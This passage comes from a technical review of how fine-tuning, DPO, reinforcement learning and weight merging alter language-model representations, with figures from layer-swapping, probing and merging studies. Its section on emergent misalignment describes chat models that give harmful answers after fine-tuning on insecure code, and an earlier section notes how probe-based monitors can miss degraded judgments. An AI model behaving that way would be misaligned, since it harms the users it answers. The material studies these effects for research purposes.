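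SFT made the judgments worse in both models tested, OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open model. Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′, Apertus | d′, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, first 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, first 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

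The outcome depended on which version supplied the lower layers, even though most of the 32 layers came from the other version in three of the four mixtures. Yet at the tokens of the text, CKA between the base and SFT models was between 0.97 and 0.999. Laubrock notes that these values are biased upwards because they are based on only 238 texts.

Some mixtures also behaved unlike either original model. With only the first layer from the SFT model, Apertus reached a d′ of 0.73, better than either the base or the SFT version. On short chat messages, the early base layers again removed most of SFT's effect, but the early SFT layers were not enough to produce it. Combining layers did little harm on a control task that SFT had hardly affected. But the models did well on that task, while their authorship judgments were close to chance and so easier to disturb. The results show that early weights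 can carry the change, but not that the early layers complete the computation.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested how far changes in late layers depend on changes in early ones. Zhou found the first token on which a base and a tuned model disagreed, and measured Y, the logit of the tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's. If U is the source of the early layers, L the source of the late ones, B the base model and D the tuned model, the dependence is

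C = [Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)] − [Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)].

Installing the tuned late layers had a larger effect on top of tuned early layers than on top of base early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the effects averaged 2.44 and 0.76 respectively, counting roughly the last 40% of layers as late. About two thirds of the late layers' effect in the tuned models therefore depended on the early layers also being tuned.

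The maths model OpenMath2 was an exception. Its late layers raised Y on maths prompts by 3.43 when placed on top of the base model's early layers and by 3.28 on top of its own, so they worked about as well without the early changes. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already supplied what this maths training needed.

A controlled experiment supports a similar explanation. Zhou used LoRA to teach models identical answers in four formats, requested either in ordinary language or by invented codes such as "::DAX::". The late layers depended more on the tuned early layers with the codes than with ordinary language, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible reason is that the early layers had to learn what the codes meant.

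Other behaviours also depend on changes below the top of the network. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how cues in a prompt bias a model's answers. Copying the attention patterns of a band of middle layers between checkpoints transferred 61% to 73% of the difference made by post-training. Random sets of six layers from outside the circuit transferred less than 30%, a control that most of these studies lack.

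*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads that make a model agree with its user. The strongest late heads had almost the same effect before and after instruction tuning (0.117 and 0.118). The effect of the ten early heads that were strongest after tuning more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. Choosing heads by their strength after tuning exaggerates the growth, but a line fitted to the early heads' effects before and after tuning also has a slope above 1 (1.33).

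### Choosing layers to train

The idea that the best layers to train depend on the task predates this work on language models. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers to new data by training one block of layers and freezing the rest. For blurred or noisy images, training the first block worked best, beating training the whole network by almost 3 percentage points. A middle block was best when the classes contained new kinds of object, and the last layer was best when only the labels changed. They argue that training should change only the part of the computation that no longer fits, because changing the rest mainly causes overfitting when there is little data.

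In language models, too, the most useful layers to train vary between experiments. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) applied preference training to only the three lowest or only the three highest layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Training the lowest layers gave a win rate of 16.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, while training the highest gave 4.1%. The lowest layers did better here, although training the first fifth of layers had worked badly in the maths experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

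The middle layers have a smaller advantage in some other models. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, trained LoRA on the middle half of the layers in three models of about 7 billion parameters. The models scored 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher on GSM8K than with LoRA in all layers, though the all-layer scores came from an earlier paper. On a coding test, however, Mistral-7B scored 40.6% with LoRA in the middle half, 43.8% with LoRA in all layers, and 48.2% with LoRA in a set of layers chosen by how much each transformed its input.

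Another approach is to choose layers by their importance in the base model. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, set each layer's attention or MLP output to zero and measured the effect on the model's prediction. They then trained only the most important 30% of layers. On commonsense questions, this scored 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than training every layer with LoRA in four models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the same at 8 billion and 0.2 points lower at 32 billion.

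Zuo and colleagues also measured layer importance in a small model after LoRA training on four datasets. The seven most important layers overlapped by only 39.5% on average between datasets, and only the first three layers were in the top seven for every dataset. In a separate test on a model with 36 layers, training the 12 layers they selected gave 18% lower perplexity than training the last 12 layers and 12% lower than training the first 12. Training all 36 gave less than half the perplexity of the best selection.

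A layer's importance in the base model can also be a reason not to train it. *ADEPT* (2025) finds that masking lower layers does the most damage, and takes this as support for adding new capacity in the deeper ones. Zuo and colleagues train the important layers to learn a task faster, while *ADEPT* leaves them alone to protect general ability. The better choice depends on how much forgetting a developer can accept.

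A depth profile measures how much each layer changed when training could change all of them. It doesn't show what would happen if only some could change, so a developer can use it at most to pick candidate layers to train. The developer can then compare these candidates with a random set of layers of the same size, on both held-out data and a test of older abilities.

### Choosing layers to monitor

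A depth profile is more useful to someone who already monitors a model with a probe. If similarity at the probe's layer has dropped, the probe may no longer fit that layer's vectors and needs checking. High similarity is weaker evidence that the probe still fits, because it depends on which inputs and tokens the profile covers.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two had similar representations at corresponding depths on web text, but similarity was much lower in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. Comparing the models only on web text would have missed this difference.

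The amount of change also depends on token position. In the three models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each training stage, CKA was 0.97 or more on the tokens of the text, but its median across layers was only 0.65 to 0.85 at the position where the model produces its answer. Probes on the text tokens could still separate human from AI writing after post-training, even where the models' answers could not. A monitor reading only those tokens could therefore have kept working without detecting that the models' judgments had got worse. In Apertus and OLMo 2, patching the text's vectors at layer 16 did not transfer the difference between base and SFT models, but patching the positions after the text did. To detect this kind of change, a monitor has to cover those later positions and compare its readings with the model's answers.

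## How preference and safety training differ from task fine-tuning

Most of the models compared so far learned from example answers. Preference and safety training often use other objectives, which could change a model's representations differently. But developers also tend to run reinforcement learning with lower learning rates and on text closer to what the model already writes, and either could explain a difference in representations. Chopra's safety run can't be used to separate these explanations because it used SFT, as did the three tasks it was compared with.

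### Toxic features that survive preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

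Before training, Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that produce toxic text. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ).

The vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, the function g turns the input's match with kᵢ into an activation mᵢ, and the neuron adds vᵢ to the hidden vector. A probe trained on last-layer vectors recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. Among the 128 neurons whose vᵢ pointed closest to the probe's direction, many had a vᵢ that made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's vectors lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

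They then built 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences for DPO, which converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed, and all of them, including the toxic vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. The toxic neurons became less active because earlier layers now shifted the hidden vector away from the region that activates them.

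This shift was the sum of many tiny changes. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If the activation is −0.1 and DPO changes the neuron's vector by −d, the neuron's contribution changes by (−0.1) × (−d), or 0.1d. One such change is negligible, but many in the same direction can move the hidden vector noticeably. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses toxic features without removing them. This resembles the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found after task fine-tuning, except that the change is spread over many layers.

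Later work confirmed that the change is distributed but found that the toxic neurons matter less than this account implies. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They then set the activations of chosen neurons in each untuned model to those neurons' average values after DPO. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used.

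| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons set to DPO values | All neurons whose toxic contribution fell set to DPO values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of these neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. In two models, the last column shows a larger reduction in toxicity than DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose shifts increased toxicity.

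Neither study trained the same models by SFT on the harmless continuations alone, so the small, scattered changes may not be specific to DPO. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes DPO as a push along one shared direction, but its evidence is limited to Llama models of about 7 billion parameters.

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. The lost probability can then go to other responses, including harmful ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2025) traces this problem to pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses have similar hidden vectors. Filtering out such pairs reduced the harm in the paper's experiments. SFT on the preferred responses avoids this failure because its loss falls only if those responses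 become more likely.

### How the shape of the representations changes during training

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) follows models through training instead of comparing only the start and the end. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points, here the hidden vectors of a few hundred prompts. The method links every two points that are closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. As it grows, points join into clusters, clusters merge, and rings of points can close into loops that later fill in. The method records the distance at which each cluster merges and each loop appears and disappears.

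This record can show whether the cloud as a whole clumps or spreads, but unlike CKA, it doesn't include which prompt is where. Swapping two prompts would leave the shape unchanged, so the method is poorly suited to testing whether a model still represents a particular fact.

Malhotra and colleagues tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, all from a public collection of human preferences. They call these three "alignment objectives", but every run used SFT with LoRA on the preferred answers, and only the data differed. They saved the model every five steps early in training and measured how much the record of loops changed between consecutive saved versions.

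The cloud's shape changed fastest near the start of training and then settled. The rate of change peaked at about step 20 in Gemma-3-1B and between steps 5 and 10 in the two larger models. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, change was more concentrated in the first third of training than when the checkpoints were shuffled. Simpler measures, such as movement of the cloud's centre, showed the same early burst, but it subsided sooner.

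The type of data made little difference to this burst. With three runs per dataset in three of the models, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant difference between the datasets (p = 0.92 to 0.998). By the end of training, all three datasets had moved the shape in broadly the same direction, but harmless answers had usually moved it furthest. These later differences come from single runs, so they could be ordinary variation between runs.

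The starting model seemed to matter more. In the three base models, the distances at which clusters merged became less even, which happens when some points bunch together and others stay apart. In Phi-3-mini, the only model that was already instruction-tuned, these distances became more even. Phi-3-mini also began refusing harmful requests more often, at rates of 8% to 40%, while the base models stayed at 2% to 3%. Because only one model was already instruction-tuned, the contrast could equally come from Phi-3's architecture or pretraining data.

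### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the objective more directly. It compares public models before and after SFT and reinforcement learning (RL), counting DPO and similar methods as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread almost evenly across the layers.

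Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well on average as the fully trained ones, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training. The researchers conclude that RL trains a small subnetwork within the model.

Their own further comparisons suggest that the objective is not the main cause. What mattered more was whether the training text resembled what the model already tended to write:

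| Method | Starting point and training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on its own answers, filtered for quality | 91.2% |
| SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, on answers from elsewhere | 6.8% |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT had made such text familiar | 81.4% |
| DPO | Zephyr-7B, without such preparation | 7.7% |

These runs also differ in other ways, including the model, so they are not a controlled experiment, but both methods appear in both groups. Penalising distance from the starting model made almost no difference to how many weights changed. In an RL run on Qwen2.5-7B, 69.8% stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. This counts against a suggestion by Lee and colleagues that such a penalty explains why DPO's changes are so small, though the number of changed weights does not measure the size of the changes.

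Many of the weights may appear unchanged only because of rounding. Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their RL training in a more precise format. Performance was identical, but training no longer left weights unchanged.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that most weights keep the same bfloat16 value after a training step because the updates are too small to change it. In models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights received a training signal at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. A weight w has to change by roughly |w|/256 before its rounded value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of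 0.02. At their learning rate, a typical step is about 0.000003, so that weight needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. A more precise copy of the weights, kept during training, accumulates these small steps.

Miahi and Belilovsky also found that learning rates much above this level made RL unstable, so the low rates are partly something RL requires. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports similar results in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, again measured on bfloat16 weights, and found that the changes were spread evenly across the layers.

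RL leaves more of the stored weights unchanged than SFT does, even when changes are counted more carefully. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, but a bfloat16 weight near 0.001 changes in steps of about 0.000008, so they missed some real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test that adjusts to the size of each weight, and finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In some models, RL therefore changes well over half of the weights, too many to call a small subnetwork.

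Rounding may also partly explain why separate training runs change many of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Small weights need smaller updates before their rounded values change, so they would tend to appear changed in any run.

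### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Changing fewer weights does not necessarily preserve more of a model's abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. For the same gain on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their performance on tests of earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after maths training.

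The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as the average over the task's inputs of

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over possible answers y. In a small image-classification experiment that they could train to completion, this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever method they used. In the language models it explained 71%.

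Distances between hidden vectors before and after training did much worse, explaining 52% to 55% in the image experiment. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. So how far representations move is only a rough guide to what a model forgets. However, these plain distances do not show which features changed.

To find out why RL changed the model's outputs less, they varied whether the answers came from the model itself and whether training also penalized wrong answers. An RL method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. A preference method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. The protection of old abilities therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

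Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Training it only on its own correct answers moves it towards 80% A and 20% B, so it still prefers A. SFT on examples that always give B results in the same accuracy but reverses that preference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof uses KL with π and π₀ swapped, and this version predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment (93%).

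SFT can also cause less forgetting if its examples are chosen well. In the image experiment, SFT on labels designed to stay as close as possible to the starting model's outputs caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. Together with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, this suggests that the source of the training text explains much of the apparent difference between the two methods. The evidence on forgetting comes from fairly small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they cannot explain why larger shifts in output damage old abilities.

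### How later training wears alignment away

Narrow fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training even if the new data never mention safety. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that some chat models fine-tuned on code with security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) builds on this finding.

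Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code removes the effects of alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. To test this, Giordani compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code. At each layer, Giordani defined an "alignment direction" as the difference between the average vectors of the instruct and base models, then measured how far along this direction each model's vectors lay. In the early layers, the insecure-code model was close to the instruct model, but from about layer 30 on, it drifted towards the base model.

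This pattern fits the argument but does not establish it. The same drift appeared on ordinary code and factual questions, and Giordani had no comparison model fine-tuned on harmless data, so any further training might move the vectors back in this way. The measure also covers only movement along the line between the base and instruct models. If the base model is at (0, 0) and the instruct model at (10, 0), a tuned model at (5, 20) counts as halfway back, even though it is further from the base model than the instruct model is.

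Giordani's output measurements have a similar weakness. The table gives the average log probability that each model assigned to sets of existing answers. Values closer to zero mean the model was more likely to write those answers.

| Answers | Instruct | Base | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −105 | −50 | −18 |
| Harmful advice | −235 | −171 | −165 |
| Ordinary code | −91 | −58 | −39 |
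| Truthful factual answers | −77 | −43 | −34 |

The insecure-code model is much closer to the base model than to the instruct model on harmful advice, as Giordani's account predicts, but also on ordinary code and truthful answers. The instruct model assigns lower probability to all these texts, perhaps because they are not in its own style, so losing that style could produce the same figures as losing safety.

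Giordani also reports that insecure code and the same code with an educational request produce "opposing" training signals. This may be an effect of the calculation, which subtracts the overall average before comparing the signals. For example, the signals (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The result shows that the signals differ, but not that they would train the model in opposite ways.

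A rival account holds that narrow training activates something the model already has, either a general direction for misaligned behaviour or a harmful "persona" learned from characters in its pretraining text. On this account, writing insecure code is one expression of the persona, so training on such code strengthens the persona and affects answers on other topics. The features identified by Kassem and colleagues fit this account, since adding them to models from before the narrow training usually produced the trained behaviour. However, the added vectors may have supplied that behaviour themselves rather than activated something already in the model.

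Giordani also found a shared direction, but interprets it as a safety mechanism that training on insecure code weakens. At the last layer, one of the main directions in which instruction tuning changed the vectors for insecure code closely matched the main direction for harmful advice. This comparison used only the base and instruct models, so it does not show that training on insecure code changed the direction. When Giordani replaced the harmful advice with refusals, the match became strongly negative, which Giordani takes as a sign that the direction separates harm from refusal. But the method assigns each direction's sign arbitrarily, so the negative match may only mean that refusals involve the same direction.

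The two accounts are hard to tell apart because weakening a safety direction and strengthening its opposite can move a vector in the same way. But if narrow training only removes alignment, the tuned model should be no more harmful than the base model under the same prompts. If it activates a persona, the tuned model could be more harmful, and its vectors could move in a direction that the vectors of a model fine-tuned on secure code do not.

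## Why averaging weights can preserve representations

Developers can also change a model's representations without further training by merging several fine-tuned versions of one base model. This often works, largely because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from a shared starting point. In general, averaging two good sets of weights could produce a useless model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

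### The main merging rules

Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, θ₁ to θₖ the weights of k fine-tuned versions, and τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ the task vector of version i.

| Rule | Merged weights |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (1/k) Σ θᵢ |
| Task arithmetic | θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ |
| Spherical interpolation (two models) | [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂ |
| TIES | θ₀ + λ × (average of the τᵢ after trimming and sign selection) |
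| DARE | Any of the rules above, after randomly thinning each τᵢ |

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of models fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model, tries adding the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the average does not get worse on held-out data.

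"Model soups" fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, an image-text model, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best single version scored 80.4% on ImageNet and averaged 47.8% on five test sets of less familiar images, such as sketches. The greedy soup, which averages the weights of versions selected by their effect on held-out accuracy, scored 81.0% and 50.8%. Running all the models and averaging their outputs gave almost the same result (81.2% and 50.8%) but took many times as much compute.

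Task arithmetic combines models fine-tuned on different tasks. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds task vectors, the weight changes from fine-tuning, to give one model several abilities, and subtracts a task vector to remove an ability. The number λ sets how much of each task vector to apply. With two models and λ = ½, adding their task vectors is the same as averaging their weights.

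Spherical interpolation (SLERP) moves along an arc between two weight vectors instead of a straight line, which keeps the merged vector from becoming shorter than the originals. At the midpoint, each model gets a weight of 0.71 if the angle between the vectors is 90 degrees, but 0.5005 if it is 5 degrees. The angle is small for models that have moved little from the same base, so the arc between them is almost a straight line.

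TIES and DARE are designed to reduce conflicts between updates. TIES sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative changes, and averages only the changes in the larger group. If three models change a weight by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, TIES averages the first two and gets 0.2, while a plain average gives 0.07. DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, each multiplied by ten, so the expected change to each weight stays the same.

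### A merge small enough to work by hand

Take a network with one hidden unit, whose output for an input x is v × ReLU(wx). Suppose the base model has v = w = 1, and fine-tuning produces one parent with both weights at 1.2 and another with both at 0.8. For x = 1:

| | Hidden value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A (1.2, 1.2) | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Parent B (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Average of the parents' values | 1.00 | 1.04 |
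| Merged model (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The merged model's hidden value matches the parents' average exactly, and its output misses by 0.04. If the parents' weights are v ± a and w ± b, their average output is

½[(v + a)(w + b) + (v − a)(w − b)] = vw + ab,

while the merged model gives vw. The gap is ab, the product of the two weight shifts, here 0.2 × 0.2. Halving both shifts would cut the gap to 0.01, a quarter of its size, but would only halve the difference between the parents' outputs, from 0.8 to 0.4. As updates get smaller, the merging error therefore shrinks faster than the changes that fine-tuning made.

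This calculation assumes that the hidden unit is active in both parents. Suppose instead that v = 1 in both parents, but w = 1 in one and w = −1 in the other. One parent then responds only to positive inputs and the other only to negative ones, so the average of their outputs is 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = −1. Averaging their weights gives w = 0, so the merged model outputs 0 for every input.

### Why a shared starting point matters

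Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can fail even if the networks compute the same function. For example, a network that adds ReLU(w₁x) and ReLU(w₂x) computes the absolute value of x when its weights are (1, −1). With weights (−1, 1) it computes the same thing, because the two hidden units have only swapped places. The average of the two networks has weights (0, 0) and always outputs 0.

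A layer's n hidden units can be ordered in n! ways without changing the network's function, and separate training runs settle on unrelated orderings. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that averaging such networks combines units with different roles. Fine-tuning from shared weights avoids this problem because corresponding units start with the same roles, and small updates tend to preserve them. Prakash and colleagues' patching experiments support this for Llama-7B, since the base model could directly use attention-head outputs from its fine-tuned versions.

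Before averaging the weights of two separately trained networks, researchers can reorder the units of one to match the other. This can work, but the ResNet image classifiers in one set of tests had to be 32 times wider than usual, according to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) extends the matching to larger collections of networks by giving them all the same ordering.

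Two models θ₁ and θ₂ have **linear mode connectivity** if the loss L, the training error, stays low all the way along the straight line between them:

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≤ max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂)) + ε, for every α from 0 to 1,

where ε is a small tolerance. Two networks trained separately from the start usually lack this property. But if researchers train one network briefly, copy it, and train the copies separately, the results are usually connected. For a small ResNet on a standard image dataset, five passes through the data before copying are enough. Pretraining can be seen as a very long version of this shared phase.

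### When averaged weights give averaged features

Linear mode connectivity concerns only the loss, which could stay low even if the hidden vectors changed in complicated ways. Zhou, Yang and colleagues therefore compared the vectors at each layer. Let fₗ(θ) be the hidden vectors after layer l in a model with weights θ. Two models have **layerwise linear feature connectivity** if, for every layer and every α from 0 to 1, there is a positive number c such that

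c × fₗ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) = αfₗ(θ₁) + (1 − α)fₗ(θ₂).

Whenever two image classifiers had linear mode connectivity, the merged model's vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the weighted average of the parents' vectors, though their lengths could differ. This held in nearly every layer and across several model designs. The parents' vectors clearly differed from each other, so the match was not trivial. Merging separately trained networks without reordering their neurons gave a much poorer match.

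They also proved that two conditions together produce the property in ReLU networks. Averaging the inputs to each ReLU must give the same result as averaging its outputs, which fails when the parents' weights are 1 and −1. The parents must also satisfy

(W₁ − W₂)(H₁ − H₂) = 0,

where H₁ and H₂ are the hidden vectors entering a layer and W₁ and W₂ are that layer's weights. In the first worked example, both differences are 0.4, so the product is 0.16, and a quarter of that is the gap of 0.04. In a large network the product can be close to zero even when neither difference is, provided that the weights differ mainly in directions along which the two models' hidden vectors agree.

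These tests used pairs of models trained on the same task. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, extended the idea to models fine-tuned from one base on different tasks. **Cross-task linearity** drops the factor c and requires the lengths to match as well:

fₗ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αfₗ(θ₁) + (1 − α)fₗ(θ₂).

This relationship held approximately in small image networks, in vision transformers and in T5, an early text model, even though models fine-tuned on different tasks need not have linear mode connectivity. To test whether averaged hidden vectors are useful, the vectors of two fine-tuned vision models were averaged at one layer and passed through the remaining layers of the pretrained model. The combination could do both tasks, whereas with vectors from only one fine-tuned model, it could do only that model's task.

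Pretraining mattered more than the choice of tasks. In a small image network, the approximation improved as they lengthened pretraining, and it was also better when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. Making the two fine-tuning tasks more alike had little effect. They also derived a limit on the error in a model's output, leaving out terms that become negligible for small updates:

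error ≤ ½ α(1 − α) × curvature × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Curvature here measures how sharply the output bends as the weights change. In the worked example, the curvature is 1 and the squared distance between the parents is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. With α = ½, the limit is 0.04, which equals the gap we calculated by hand.

The approximation ignores nonlinear effects that real fine-tuned models depend on. Strictly linear models would merge perfectly by this standard, but *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that replacing fine-tuned CLIP models with linear approximations made the merged model less accurate. The linear versions kept a larger share of their accuracy after merging, but they were less accurate to begin with. Zhou, Chen and colleagues left large language models to future work, so the evidence for the models that developers merge most often is indirect.

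Even with perfect linearity, averaging would change each parent's representations. If a feature has strength 1 in one parent and 0 in the other, it has strength 0.5 in their average. Later layers may still be able to use it, or it may be too weak to affect the answer. The distance between a merged model's vectors and those of a fine-tuned parent, known as representation bias, can therefore be large even when averaging works as the theory predicts.

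### Whether updates have to align

In 2026, two groups argued that merging succeeds when the parents' updates agree. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Many merged models did worse than their better parent on both ImageNet and the five less familiar test sets, and only some did better on both. The parents' task vectors were well aligned in an example of a successful pair and poorly aligned in an example of an unsuccessful one.

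The merging rule itself could produce this pattern. They used Model Stock, which multiplies the average update in each layer by

2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the two updates. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 the rule applies 89% of the average update, but at 0.2 it applies only 33%. Poorly aligned pairs therefore end up close to the pretrained model and lose much of what fine-tuning taught them, whether or not their updates conflict.

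Wortsman and colleagues had found the opposite with plain averaging. Averaging CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet improved accuracy more, relative to the parents' average, when the angle between the updates was closer to 90 degrees. The parents' average is easier to beat than the better parent. Some difference between the parents must help, since averaging two identical models changes nothing.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer broader evidence in *Demystifying Mergeability*, using models fine-tuned on different tasks. They fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs for each size with five rules, and used 28 measurements of each pair to predict how much accuracy remained after merging. To test the predictions, they held out every pair that involved a given task. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so well over half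 of the variation typically remained unexplained.

The distance between the parents' gradients was the most consistent predictor. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five rules and at both sizes. A small distance between task vectors also predicted better merging every time, in line with the worked example. But how much each measurement contributed to the prediction varied with the rule, even between plain averaging and task arithmetic, which for two models differ only in how strongly they scale the updates.

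This conflicts with *Will it Merge?*, in which Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that how well an update merges depends mostly on the update itself, not on the updates it is merged with. They trained 639 LoRA updates for Llama-3.2-3B, each correcting the model's answer to one factual question, and merged each with random sets of the others. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already given the right answer almost as much probability as its top choice. The size of the update and the strength of its main direction hardly mattered, with rank correlations of about 0.1. Across 81 tasks in a Mistral model, updates also merged better on tasks the base model already did well.

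A likely reason is that merging dilutes each update, and a diluted update is more likely to be enough if the base model needed only a small change. Update size was still relevant in the Mistral model, where the updates that merged worst were on average about twice as large as the others.

Their evidence that merge partners don't matter is weaker. They showed that updates that had survived every random merge also survived with partners that merged badly. Updates selected this way would be expected to do well in further merges, so the result is little evidence about other updates. The two studies also cover different cases, LoRA in language models and full fine-tuning in image models, so both findings could hold in their own settings.

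### A soup made from one model

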